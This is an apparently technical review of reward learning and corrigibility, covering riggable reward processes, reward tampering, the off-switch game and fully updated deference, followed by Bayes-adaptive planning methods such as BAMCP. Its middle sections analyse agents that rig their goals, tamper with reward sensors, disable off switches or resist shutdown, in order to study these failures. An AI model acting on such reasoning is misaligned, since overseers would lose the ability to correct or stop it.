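Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define a reward-learning process as a rule that gives each reward function R a probability after each complete history h. The agent tries to maximize the reward function it ends up with, so the value of a policy π is

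The value of a policy π is V(π) = Σ P(h | π) Σ P(R | h) R(h), where the outer sum is over histories h and the inner sum is over reward functions R.

The history appears in both P(R | h) and R(h). The agent can therefore raise this value either by doing better under a given reward function or by raising the probability of a reward function that gives high rewards.

In the main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is easier to succeed in, so the banker reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor one gives 1. The child's beliefs about its parents determine whether it can manipulate this process.

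Suppose it knows that they agree, but not on which career. The right answer is then a fact about the world, and either parent will reveal it. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable. Formally, there is a fixed rule P(R | w) that links reward functions to possible worlds, and

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | w) P(w | h), with the sum running over the worlds w.

Learning the reward function is then ordinary Bayesian learning about the world.

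Now suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". It can choose its career by choosing which parent to ask. This process is riggable because the expected reward function depends on the agent's policy.

If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the chance of "banker" is 1/2 whichever parent the child asks. The process is therefore unriggable, and the expected reward function is a martingale, just as beliefs are. But the child can still influence the outcome. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's choice of parent, not any prior fact, determines which career is right. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but this example shows that the reverse is false.

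An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally earns a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions so that it earns 1 if the other side wins. The swap leaves each reward function with a probability of 1/2, but the agent will make it because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

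Armstrong and colleagues also prove that every unriggable process has the same expected reward function as some uninfluenceable process over a large enough set of worlds. The two are therefore equivalent for an agent that maximizes expected reward. However, the uninfluenceable process can look strange. For the child with independent parents, it uses 3/2 of the banker function minus 1/2 of the doctor function in the world where both parents say "banker". The theorem therefore doesn't show that an unriggable process is safe, because the facts it supposedly learns may have little to do with what anyone meant to teach.

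### Losing reward under every goal

An agent with a riggable process may accept an outcome that is worse under every goal it might end up with. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because it expects 10 − 1 = 9 as a banker and only 1 as a doctor. Yet with either reward function held fixed, asking the father would give 1 more.

Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy "sacrifices reward with certainty" when some other policy is guaranteed to do better under every reward function that the process could produce. They prove that an optimal agent never does this if its process is unriggable. The average reward function is then the same under both policies, so the policy that does better under every function must have the higher value.

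If the process is riggable, there is always a way to relabel the reward functions so that the optimal agent does sacrifice reward with certainty. Relabeling changes what each function pays but keeps the rule that links functions to histories. The proof finds the last point at which two actions, a and b, lead to different average reward functions. It then assigns these payoffs:

| Average reward function | Payoff after action a | Payoff after action b |
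|---|---|---|
| the one that a leads to | 1 | 2 |
| the one that b leads to | −1 | 0 |

The agent compares the 1 it would get from a with the 0 it would get from b, and takes a. But in both rows, b gives a reward 1 higher than a. The theorem means that a riggable agent's learning rule does nothing to prevent this behavior, so the designer has to rely on the rewards happening to be harmless. It doesn't imply that every riggable agent will behave this way with its actual rewards.

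### The child in a grid

Armstrong and colleagues tested the example in a grid of twelve squares. The father is one square west of the agent's starting point and the mother is two squares east. Some money, worth 10 under the banker function, is one square north, and a stethoscope, worth 1 under the doctor function, is one square south. Each move subtracts 0.1 from the agent's reward. The first parent the agent visits fixes its reward function, and until then the agent gives each function a weight of 1/2.

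They compared this standard agent with a "counterfactual" agent, whose reward function is always the one the mother would name, whether or not it asks her. They also judged both agents by the mother's answer.

| What the agent expects | Standard agent's best policy | Its reward by its own count | Its reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
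| Both say "doctor" | take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers, equally likely | ask the father and do as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | ask the father and do as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say, but its reward function changes only when she says it. It therefore takes five moves to visit her and then reach the money, when it could have reached the money in one. Going straight north is better under both reward functions, so the agent sacrifices reward with certainty.

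In the second case, the agent refuses to ask because it knows that either parent would tell it to become a doctor, which would leave it with a reward function worth at most 1. If it doesn't ask, half its weight stays on the banker function, so it expects 1/2 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 from taking the money. The earlier examples of agents that avoided information involved costs, distrust or an unusual decision rule. This agent avoids it because the answer would replace a high-reward goal with a low-reward one.

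In the third case, the agent asks the father only because he is closer. When the parents disagree, it picks up the wrong object and earns −0.3, which lowers its average to 2.45.

The agents learned these policies with plain Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state and improves those estimates by trial and error. Q-learning has no model of the world and doesn't explicitly forecast anything. It could still find these policies because each state included both the agent's location and its current view of its reward function, which gave 12 × 3 = 36 states. Visits to the mother led to high-value states, so the agents learned to visit her. A designer therefore can't rule out this kind of manipulation just by leaving out a planner.

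The rewards in the table follow from simple arithmetic, so the experiment mainly shows that an ordinary learning algorithm will find the policies. The algorithm found them slowly when the parents' answers were independent. The grid is far too small to show how often larger systems would find them.

### The goal the agent would have been given

The counterfactual agent is one example of a general fix, which Armstrong and colleagues explain with instructions in an envelope. If an agent is told to maximize the reward function that was in an envelope an hour ago, it can't influence its goal. If it is told to maximize the one that will be there an hour from now, it can write its own reward function. If it is told to maximize the one that would have been there had nobody turned the agent on, it can still write something, but doing so doesn't reveal what would have been there.

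To apply the repair, the designer picks a default policy. In each possible world, the agent then uses the reward function it would have learned by following that policy:

P(R | w) = Σ P(h | default policy, w) P(R | h), with the sum running over the histories h.

This makes any reward-learning process uninfluenceable, but the designer has to choose a good default policy. The counterfactual agent did well in the grid partly because its default policy was to walk to the mother, and her answer was correct by definition. If the father's answer had been correct instead, the same agent would have averaged 2.25 in the case with independent parents.

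The agent also has to work out what would have happened in events it never observes, which can take a lot of computation. It may ignore a real correction if people would not have made that correction under the default policy. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. A designer who wants an uninfluenceable process therefore has to settle many details in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

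One can also repair the process algebraically by adding a correction to the reward function after each action so that the average never changes. This makes the process unriggable, but it can produce mixtures such as 3/2 of one reward function minus 1/2 of another. An agent with that mixture has a reason to work against one of the goals it was supposed to be learning about.

### Agents that ignore changes to their goals

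*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) studies agents whose reward function can change while they run. In its example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. When the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects the error. The agent can also step on two squares that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and 1.

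A standard agent, which maximizes whatever reward it will receive, sets both rewards to 1 and then collects everything. As a remedy, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested in 2007 that the agent judge all future events by its current reward function. Such an agent gains nothing from increasing the rewards that its later reward function assigns.

Its behavior depends on what it predicts about its own future choices. If it predicts that a corrected reward function would make it collect diamonds, it will avoid the user and keep gathering rocks. Everitt and colleagues call this agent "TI-considering", where TI stands for time inconsistency, the problem that Strotz's planners had. A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as if its current reward function would guide all its later choices. It has no reason to avoid the user or touch the reward squares, so it passes the user on its way, receives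 the correction and gathers diamonds.

In the terms used earlier, the first agent is sophisticated about changes to its goals and the second is naive. Sophistication helps an agent achieve its current goal, which is a problem if that goal is a mistake. But the naive agent won't protect its reward function from accidents either, and it doesn't prepare for later goals, so it might break something that matters under a corrected reward function.

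The argument for the naive agent depends on the assumptions that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that it rewards states of the world, not the agent for having a particular reward function. The first assumption fails if others can read the reward function. The agent might then change its reward function to convince them that it will cooperate.

Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore changes of this kind. This is compatible with the results in the grid with the parents, because the agent there was trying to maximize the reward function it ended up with, and its state recorded which function that was.

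An agent can also plan for changes without resisting them if it treats the right reward function as an unknown fact and the user's instructions as evidence about it. Everitt and colleagues call this "direct learning". Such an agent visits the user as soon as possible if it trusts the information it will get. It has no reason to steer its learning toward an easier goal, but it has an incentive to make the user's instructions more informative, and it might interrogate the user by force to do so.

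A direct learner also needs a model of how the user's instructions depend on the right reward function. The designer has to supply this model because the agent never observes the right reward function and so can't learn the model from experience. If the model is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest a direct learner that ignores possible future changes to its learning process. If the learning went wrong, the user could replace that process with one that always returns the current reward function, and the agent would have no reason to resist.

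An agent may even have a reason to protect the way it forms beliefs. Some designs calculate rewards from the agent's internal belief, and different models can encode the same belief differently. One predictive model might represent 90% confidence in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function would then reward the opposite behavior, although nothing in the world had changed. A TI-considering agent that foresaw this could have a reason to prevent the retraining, but a TI-ignoring agent would not.

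### Experiments on the source of reward

A direct learner's designer decides in advance what counts as evidence about the goal. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an ideal agent that must infer its goal from observed rewards. The agent can infer from a large reward that something was satisfactory, but not what it was. People may have been pleased with the state of the world, or the sending of the reward may itself have been what mattered. Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation can refute the second hypothesis.

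For example, suppose a cleaning robot is unsure whether its reward depends on the room or on what reaches its reward sensor. It could test this by holding a photograph of a clean room in front of the sensor while the room is dirty. The signal should be low if reward depends on the room and high if it depends on what reaches the sensor. The test takes one step and the answer is useful at every later step, so the value of information favors trying it. But the robot reads the result from the signal it has tampered with. The signal is high, and the robot now has a reason to keep the photograph there.

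Cohen and colleagues conclude that such an agent has an incentive to intervene in how people provide its reward. They go further in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, and argue that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind. Even the narrower conclusion assumes, among other things, that the agent takes the second hypothesis seriously and can interfere with the signal. A prior that rules out the hypothesis would remove the reason for the experiment, but the designer would then have to specify what the reward refers to, and people usually use rewards because they can't specify that.

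### The off switch as information

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the value of information to correction. A robot is considering an action with utility U for a human, but it doesn't know U. Its only aim is to maximize the human's utility. It can act immediately and bypass the off switch, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human, who knows U, either allows the action or switches the robot off.

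A rational human allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], while the better of the robot's other options is worth max(E[U], 0). This is the same comparison as in Good's theorem, so waiting is never worse. It is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

Suppose U is +1 with probability 60% and −1 with probability 40%. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the robot waits, the human allows the action in the good case and stops it in the bad case, so waiting is worth 0.6. The human's decision is therefore worth 0.4 to the robot.

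The robot waits only because it expects the human's decision to depend on U. If lightning would cut its power 40% of the time whatever the value of U, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, less than the 0.2 it expects from acting at once. An agent that models human shutdown decisions as random events unrelated to U has the same reason to disable its off switch.

Human errors have a similar effect. If the human makes the wrong decision at rate e, waiting is worth 0.6(1 − e) − 0.4e = 0.6 − e. This is more than 0.2 as long as e is below 40%. More generally, if the robot thinks the action is good with probability p, acting is worth 2p − 1 and waiting is worth p − e. When p is at least 1/2, the robot waits only if

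e < 1 − p.

The robot defers only while the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 90% sure the action is good will accept a human error rate of up to 10%, and one that is 99% sure will accept only 1%. A robot that is certain gains nothing from waiting, even if the human is perfect, and will act if there is any chance of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a model where the human signals a preference. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

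People usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues include this by letting the probability π(U) that the human allows the action rise smoothly with U. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C),

where π′ is the slope of π and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's own best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the human's decision depends on U. The second is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car that is driving a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any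 belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

A designer can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that received a noisy signal of a customer's preferences was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

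A rational human can also make decisions that look wrong to the robot, because the two have seen different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that a robot may then have an incentive to disable its switch even though the human reasons without error. If the robot has private evidence that an action is 95% likely to be good, and the human's more limited view leads to the wrong decision 10% of the time, the robot prefers to act. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a robot that learns human preferences will accept shutdown under four conditions, including that the robot knows what the human has observed and that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown. Both of these are hard to guarantee when the robot and the human have very different information.

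### When the prior leaves out the error

These results assume that the robot's uncertainty covers the mistakes that people might need to correct. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen if it doesn't. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) In one of his games, a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky action gives a reward of either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the human knows which reward the risky action will give. There is a 10% chance that a programming error reverses a sign, which makes the robot believe that the risky action's reward is either 2 or 54.

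The faulty robot is still uncertain and still treats the human's orders as evidence. But the risky action looks best to it whatever the human knows, so no order can change its choice, and it calculates that the human's information has no value. The fault coincides with the bad outcome 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5. This exceeds the game's maximum payoff of 2, so the human should expect to lose overall. An off switch doesn't help, because the robot assigns a value of 0 to shutting down and either 2 or 54 to carrying on.

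If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders, the human's expected payoff is 0.9. This works until the faulty robot finds a way to avoid the state in which the switch operates. The programmers could offer a large reward for shutting down, but then the working robot shuts down too, and the human gets nothing. They could also make shutting down worth exactly as much to the robot as carrying on, but then its behavior depends on whether avoiding the switch slightly raises or lowers its reward.

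A defender of the off-switch result can reply that a little doubt would have fixed the problem. Suppose the faulty robot gave the correct reward function a probability of 1%, and thought that people order a shutdown by mistake one time in 200. A shutdown order would then raise the probability it assigns to losing 50 from 0.5% to about 50%. The expected value of carrying on would fall to about −11, so the robot would shut down.

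Carey answers that the robot would need such doubts about everything that could matter, and that exact Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Programmers will therefore have to use approximations, which may also contain errors. He discusses a proposal by Milli and colleagues in which a robot obeys orders for a trial period and then acts on its own only if its model predicted the orders well. But a robot whose model treats a good action and a harmful one as the same action would predict the human perfectly, pass the test, and then keep performing the harmful action.

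*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes a debate over whether this way of disobeying is a feature or a bug. Disobeying is useful when the human really is wrong, as the toddler would be, but the robot may mistake competent operators for toddlers, and an off switch exists for cases in which the robot's judgment has failed. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module with code that people can verify, which would work even if the rest of the system contained serious errors. He thinks such a system is feasible, but his own games show that the robot must also have no incentive to avoid or remove the module.

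### Fully updated deference

Even a robot with a good prior may stop deferring once it has learned enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot in their game can learn about U only from the human's decision. If it had another source of information, the robot might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call this the problem of fully updated deference.

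The robot in the earlier example gives the action a 60% chance of being good. If the human errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 0.5 and acting is worth 0.2. Suppose the robot can also disable the switch and study the human's past behavior, after which it would judge the action correctly 95% of the time. This plan is worth 0.6 × 0.95 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.55.

A fixed-belief planner compares only the values 0.5 and 0.2, so it waits. A Bayes-adaptive planner also considers the third option, and it disables the switch. If the human's errors are independent of the robot's, studying first and then asking for the human's approval would be worth only about 0.51. After the study, only 3.4% of the actions the robot approves would be bad, so it would regard the human as the less reliable judge. The prospect of learning thus makes the robot resist correction before it has learned anything. The martingale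 property doesn't prevent this, because the robot predicts only that it will become more certain.

By Good's theorem, the robot would still be willing to hear the human's opinion if it could ignore it. A working off switch takes away that ability, so the robot would prefer to get the human's information without giving the human control.

To defer, the robot has to think that human behavior is informative about the right goal, and it can then learn from that behavior until it no longer needs to ask. Giving the robot uncertainty that no observation can resolve would not solve this problem. The robot would learn nothing from a shutdown order, so it would have no reason to obey. It would act on the average of its possible reward functions as if that average were its known goal.

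The most direct reply is that this is no problem if the robot ends up with the right goal, since people want an off switch because the robot might be wrong, and one that had correctly learned all their preferences would not be. This reply works only if the robot's prior includes the right values, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an account of the dispute between the critics and Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, gives the example of an AI that is unsure only about humans' favorite color, which it needs to know because it plans to fill the universe with paperclips of that color. It could learn the color perfectly and still have a disastrous goal.

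Another reply is that full updating may take a long time. In the example, the robot would keep waiting if the human's error rate were below 5%, or if its own study were less reliable. Such deference could be useful while people still understand their preferences much better than the robot does. But it would weaken as the robot improved, so it is a poor safeguard against a very capable robot with the wrong goal.

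### Correction without uncertainty

Other proposals don't require the robot to be uncertain about its goal. TI-ignoring agents are one example. Another is Elliott Thornley's proposed agent with incomplete preferences. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), this agent wouldn't need that uncertainty because it would be neutral between futures of different lengths.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that the trouble comes from using a single reward. It considers problems in which the agent can shut down and receive 0 from then on, or tamper with its rewards and receive a constant more than twice the normal maximum. The paper proves that no single reward function meets all five of its criteria for accepting correction across these problems. It proposes instead giving the agent several reward functions in strict order of priority, with safety first, so that the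 agent considers its task only after the safety functions have ruled out actions such as tampering.

The tampering part of this result applies to an agent that values whatever reward it will receive. An agent that judges the future by its present reward function would gain nothing from the larger constant, though it might still resist being shut down. A strict order of priorities removes the incentive to resist shutdown as well, but only if the designers have correctly specified what counts as shutdown and tampering. It therefore also relies on part of the system being free of serious errors.

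## How can a planner search through future beliefs at a bearable cost?

The robot that weighed waiting for approval against disabling its off switch had only a few plans to compare. In most problems, the tree of possible future beliefs is far too large to search in full. Some planners search only part of the tree or replace it with a more compact formula, but still aim for the Bayes-optimal policy.

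### How fast the tree grows

Grid5 is a common test problem, a 5 × 5 grid with a reward only in the corner diagonally opposite the start. The agent has four actions, which sometimes fail, and it has to learn where each one leads. The shortest route takes eight steps, so a planner that looks fewer than eight steps ahead finds no reward.

Grover, Basu and Dimitrakakis (2020), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling*, note that a full search has |A||S| branches per level, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. Grid5 has 4 actions and 25 states, so each level has 100 branches and eight levels give 10¹⁶ paths. A planner that examined a million paths per second would need about 300 years to choose its first move. If the prior only allows the agent to move to a neighboring square or stay where it is, each level has at most 20 branches and the search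 takes about seven hours.

With a prior richer than Dirichlet counts, the planner may also need a long approximate calculation at every branch.

### Sampling some of the branches

Sparse sampling, which Kearns, Mansour and Ng introduced in 1999, reduces the number of branches. For each action, the planner draws a few possible next states at random instead of listing them all. With M draws per action and a horizon of T steps, it searches about (|A|M)ᵀ paths. This number doesn't depend on how many states there are, but it still grows exponentially with the horizon. In Grid5, two draws per action give 8⁸, or about 17 million paths.

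In 2005, Wang and colleagues applied this method to beliefs and also limited which actions the planner explores. At each node of the tree, the planner draws one world from the belief there, solves it, and explores the action that is best in that world. BFS3, which Asmuth and Littman published in 2011, keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of each node and follows the action with the highest upper bound. Both methods focus on promising branches, but they must calculate a belief at every node they visit.

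### BAMCP: one world per simulation

Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning (BAMCP), the method that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2012, avoids those calculations. It builds a search tree with one node for each possible future history h, and repeats the following steps until its time runs out:

1. Draw one world w from the agent's present belief. This is root sampling, and w stays the same for the whole simulation.
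2. At each node, choose the action with the highest value of Q(h, a) + c √(log N(h) / N(h, a)). Q(h, a) is the average return from that action in earlier simulations, N(h) and N(h, a) count the visits to the node and the uses of the action, and c is a constant.
3. Draw the next state from the transition rule of w, and move to the node for the longer history.
4. On reaching a history that is not yet in the tree, add a node for it and continue to a fixed depth with a simple default policy. This last part is called a rollout.
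5. Use the simulated return to update the averages at every node along the path.

The agent then takes the action with the highest average at the root, observes the real result, updates its belief and plans again. The square-root term in step 2 works like an exploration bonus, but only within the search, where trying a bad action takes computing time without losing any reward.

BAMCP needs K samples and one belief update to run K simulations of T steps each. Methods that update beliefs inside the search tree need on the order of TK samples and many belief updates, according to *Better Optimism By Bayes*.

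### Two coins

BAMCP with root sampling still accounts for future belief changes, even though it never updates the belief during a simulation. A small example shows why. A coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, and the agent considers both rates equally likely. It will see one free toss and may then pay 0.60 for a bet that returns 1 if the next toss is heads. Under its present belief, the bet loses 0.10 on average.

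Suppose the planner runs 1,000 simulations. It draws the 80% coin in about 500 of them and the 20% coin in the rest. The first toss comes up heads in about 400 simulations with the 80% coin and 100 with the 20% coin. About 500 simulations therefore reach the node for "heads", and about 80% of these have the 80% coin. Bayes' rule gives the same posterior, 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.8.

At that node, the next toss comes up heads in 320 + 20 = 340 of the 500 simulations, or 68%, so betting gains 0.08 on average. At the node for "tails", betting loses 0.28 on average. So the planner finds the plan "bet only after heads", which is worth 0.04, without calculating a posterior at either node. A fixed-belief planner would assume a 50% chance of heads at both nodes and would never bet.

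The same holds for any BAMDP. If the worlds that reach a node follow the posterior there, then those that continue to the next state s′ after action a satisfy

P_next(w) ∝ P_node(w) P(s′ | s, a, w),

which is Bayes' rule. The samples follow the present belief at the root, so by induction they follow the correct posterior at every later node. The proof requires the choice of action at a node not to depend on the world in use. If the planner could look at the coin it had drawn, it would bet only with the 80% coin and expect 0.10, more than twice the plan's true value, because the agent will never have that knowledge.

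Grover and colleagues object in a footnote that the next state should ideally come from the belief at the current node, not the root. The two are the same when averaged over many simulations, but a node that only three simulations have reached contains a very rough sample of the posterior. A world with a prior probability of 0.1% appears in about one simulation in a thousand, so the search may miss it even on branches where the observations would make it likely.

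BAMCP also shows that a Bayes-adaptive planner needs to store little of a self-model. It keeps visit counts and average returns at each node, but doesn't record the belief it would hold there, such as 80% after heads. That belief is represented only by the mix of sampled worlds whose simulations reach the node.

### Lazy sampling and rollouts

Drawing a complete world is wasteful if a simulation visits only a small part of it. BAMCP therefore draws each transition rule only when the simulation first uses it. If the prior treats the rules as independent, the planner can draw them one by one. Otherwise, it first draws the quantities they share, then draws each rule consistently with those already drawn. In a maze with 264 states, this lazy sampling made planning 35 times faster.

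The default policy in the rollouts matters most when there are few simulations. Guez and colleagues trained it by Q-learning on the agent's real experience. It chooses the action with the highest estimated value half the time and a random action otherwise. Without the random actions, the rollouts would only exploit what the agent already knows.

The planner could also merge nodes whose histories give the same counts. Guez and colleagues found that this helped only slightly, because the search already tends to concentrate on one of several equivalent paths.

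### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Guez and colleagues prove that, for a suitable c, BAMCP's root value converges in probability to within ε/(1 − γ) of the Bayes-optimal value as the number of simulations grows, where ε is the size below which the planner ignores distant rewards. The proof combines the coin argument with an existing theorem about this kind of tree search.

Another test compared BAMCP's choices with Gittins indices, which give the exact answer for bandits. The choices converged slowly when the arms were almost equally good. In one case, the better arm was worth 10.088 and the other 10.0836, so choosing the wrong one would lose very little reward.

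The theorem gives no guarantee for any fixed number of simulations. Guez and colleagues acknowledge that someone could design a problem that misleads the search for a long time by hiding the best policy in a part of the tree where rewards are generally low. The theorem gives, as an example of a suitable c, any value above Rmax/(1 − γ), where Rmax is the largest reward. In the maze, one visit to the goal can earn 3 and γ is 0.95, so this threshold would be 60, but the experiments used c = 3. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the good results below, which are evidence of how the method performs in practice.

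### The benchmark

In 2012, Guez and colleagues tested BAMCP on four standard problems. The double loop has 9 states and 2 actions, and Grid10 is a 10 × 10 version of Grid5. In Dearden's maze, the agent collects up to three flags and earns one point for each when it reaches the goal. The runs lasted between 1,000 and 20,000 steps, and the limit on planning time ranged from 0.25 to 1.5 seconds per step. The table gives the average total reward.

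| Planner | Double loop | Grid5 | Grid10 | Dearden's maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMCP | 387.6 | 72.9 | 32.7 | 965.2 |
| BFS3 | 382.2 | 66.0 | 10.4 | 240.9 |
| SBOSS, which combines several sampled worlds optimistically | 371.5 | 59.3 | 21.8 | 671.3 |
| Exploration bonus | 386.0 | 67.5 | 10.0 | 184.6 |
| Bayesian Q-learning, from earlier publications | 326 | – | – | 817.6 |

BAMCP had the highest score on every problem, but its lead varied widely. In the double loop, it did almost no better than the exploration bonus method. In the maze, it scored about five times as much as the bonus method, but that method was the weakest planner in the table on that problem. The closest competitor in the maze was a form of Bayesian Q-learning from 1998, whose scores were reported without computing times.

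Guez and colleagues tuned the competing methods for each problem but used the same c for BAMCP on all of them. The bonus method needed a different bonus for each problem and did not improve with more planning time. SBOSS did worse with more samples because it became too optimistic.

They also explain why BFS3 did badly in the maze, where all rewards are zero until the agent completes a route. Its upper bounds stay too high until the tree is as deep as the solution, even if one simulation has already completed a route. BAMCP averages the returns it has simulated, so a single success makes later simulations more likely to follow the same route.

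### Planning with whole policies

Grover and colleagues repeated these tests in 2020 and added their own method, called deeper, sparser sampling. It draws N worlds from the belief, solves each one, and chooses only among the resulting N policies. It simulates each policy M times for K steps before branching again, so a search tree T steps deep has about (NM)^(T/K) leaves instead of (|A|M)ᵀ.

| Planner in the 2020 tests | Double loop | Grid5 | Grid10 | Dearden's maze |
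|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper, sparser sampling, with exactly solved worlds | 380.6 | 79.0 | 50.9 | 945.0 |
| BAMCP | 309.3 | 73.9 | 37.1 | 738.2 |
| SBOSS | 371.1 | 47.5 | 13.3 | 513.3 |
| BFS3 | 368.0 | 44.9 | 8.6 | 225.0 |

BAMCP scored much lower than before in the double loop and the maze, and about the same or slightly higher in the grids. One likely reason is that Grover and colleagues chose its settings from ten trial runs, and those settings used little of the permitted time. In the maze, BAMCP ran 1,000 simulations and took about 0.09 seconds per step, while the limit was 1.5 seconds. In 2012, it had used nearly all of the permitted time.

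But more time might not have helped. Grover and colleagues report that BAMCP's performance fell when they raised the number of simulations from 100,000 to 1,000,000. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem concerns discounted return averaged over the prior, while the tests measure total undiscounted reward in one environment.

In the maze, the new method compared four policies by simulating each one twice for 100 steps, without branching again. Each policy chose its actions from the physical state alone, so no later choice in the lookahead depended on what the agent would have learned by then. The planner did replan after every real step. Its score of 945 therefore shows that choosing well among sampled policies can be enough in this maze, but provides little evidence about the benefit of planning over future beliefs.

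Grover and colleagues also prove a bound on how far their method can fall short of the Bayes-optimal policy, assuming that beliefs settle quickly deeper in the tree. The bound can be too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.95, K = 5 and rewards of at most 1, one of its error terms is about 31, but no policy's discounted return can exceed 20.

### Priors with structure

Root sampling helps most when updating a belief takes a lot of computation. Guez and colleagues showed this with an infinite grid in which each row and column has its own unknown richness. The probability that a square holds a reward is its row's richness times its column's, so finding a reward raises the estimated chance of reward in the rest of that row and column. The posterior has no simple formula, and a complete sampled world would have infinitely many parameters. BFS3 would need an approximate calculation at every node, but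 BAMCP needs one only at the root, and lazy sampling draws parameters only for the rows and columns that a simulation visits.

Over the first 200 steps, BAMCP collected more reward when it had more time to plan. It did worse when Guez and colleagues gave it a prior that swapped the parameters for rows and columns. The only other comparison was with an agent that moved at random, so the experiment shows that BAMCP can handle the problem but not how much better it does than simpler planners.

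The mushroom task had a similarly rich prior, which allowed for more than 10²⁴ combinations of attributes and edibility. In related artificial tasks, Guez and colleagues ran 60,000 simulations per step. The planner explored freely when the tasks fell into a few types, so one result gave information about many later tasks. It skipped more tasks when nearly every one was of a new type and experiments were unlikely to be worthwhile.

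### Values as polynomials

A planner can also do most of its work before it starts to act. BEETLE, which Poupart and colleagues published in 2006, relies on the fact that the value of a fixed plan is a polynomial in the unknown probabilities. In the three-pull problem, the best plan is to keep pulling the uncertain arm until it fails and then use the safe arm. If the uncertain arm's success rate is θ, this plan is worth

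1.10 + 0.45θ + 0.45θ² + θ³.

Under the uniform prior, the averages of θ, θ² and θ³ are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, so the plan's value is 1.10 + 0.225 + 0.15 + 0.25 = 1.725, as before. Always taking the safe arm has a value of 1.65 whatever θ is. The agent can evaluate both plans under any other belief by substituting that belief's averages, and the optimal value is the value of the best plan.

In a general problem, each additional step of planning multiplies the number of terms by up to |S|, so the polynomials can still grow exponentially. BEETLE therefore replaces each polynomial after every step with the closest combination of a fixed set of simpler ones. It does this for a sample of beliefs the agent might reach. When the agent acts, it only has to update its belief and look up the best plan. The fixed set keeps the calculation manageable, but the policy is no longer exactly Bayes-optimal.

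BAMCP keeps a separate entry for each history, so it learns nothing about one history from another. In *Better Optimism By Bayes*, Guez and colleagues suggest replacing these entries with a function that estimates values from histories, so that the search can generalize between similar histories.

### Hidden states

If the agent can't observe the physical state, it has to guess both the state and the counts, as in the Tiger problem. Katt, Oliehoek and Amato (2017) adapt tree search to this case in *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search*. In its basic form, their planner starts each simulation by drawing a state and a full set of counts from the agent's belief. It copies the counts, draws transition probabilities from them at each step, and adds one to the matching count after each simulated transition.

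Copying the counts soon takes more computation than any other step. With 100 states, 4 actions and 10 observations, the planner must copy 100² × 4 + 100 × 4 × 10 = 44,000 counts before each simulation. Katt and colleagues propose three ways to reduce the work. The planner can draw one set of transition probabilities at the start of each simulation and keep it throughout, as BAMCP does, so it doesn't need to copy the counts. It can keep updating the counts but use the average probabilities they imply, which avoids drawing new ones at each step. Or all the simulations can share one set of counts, with each recording only its own changes.

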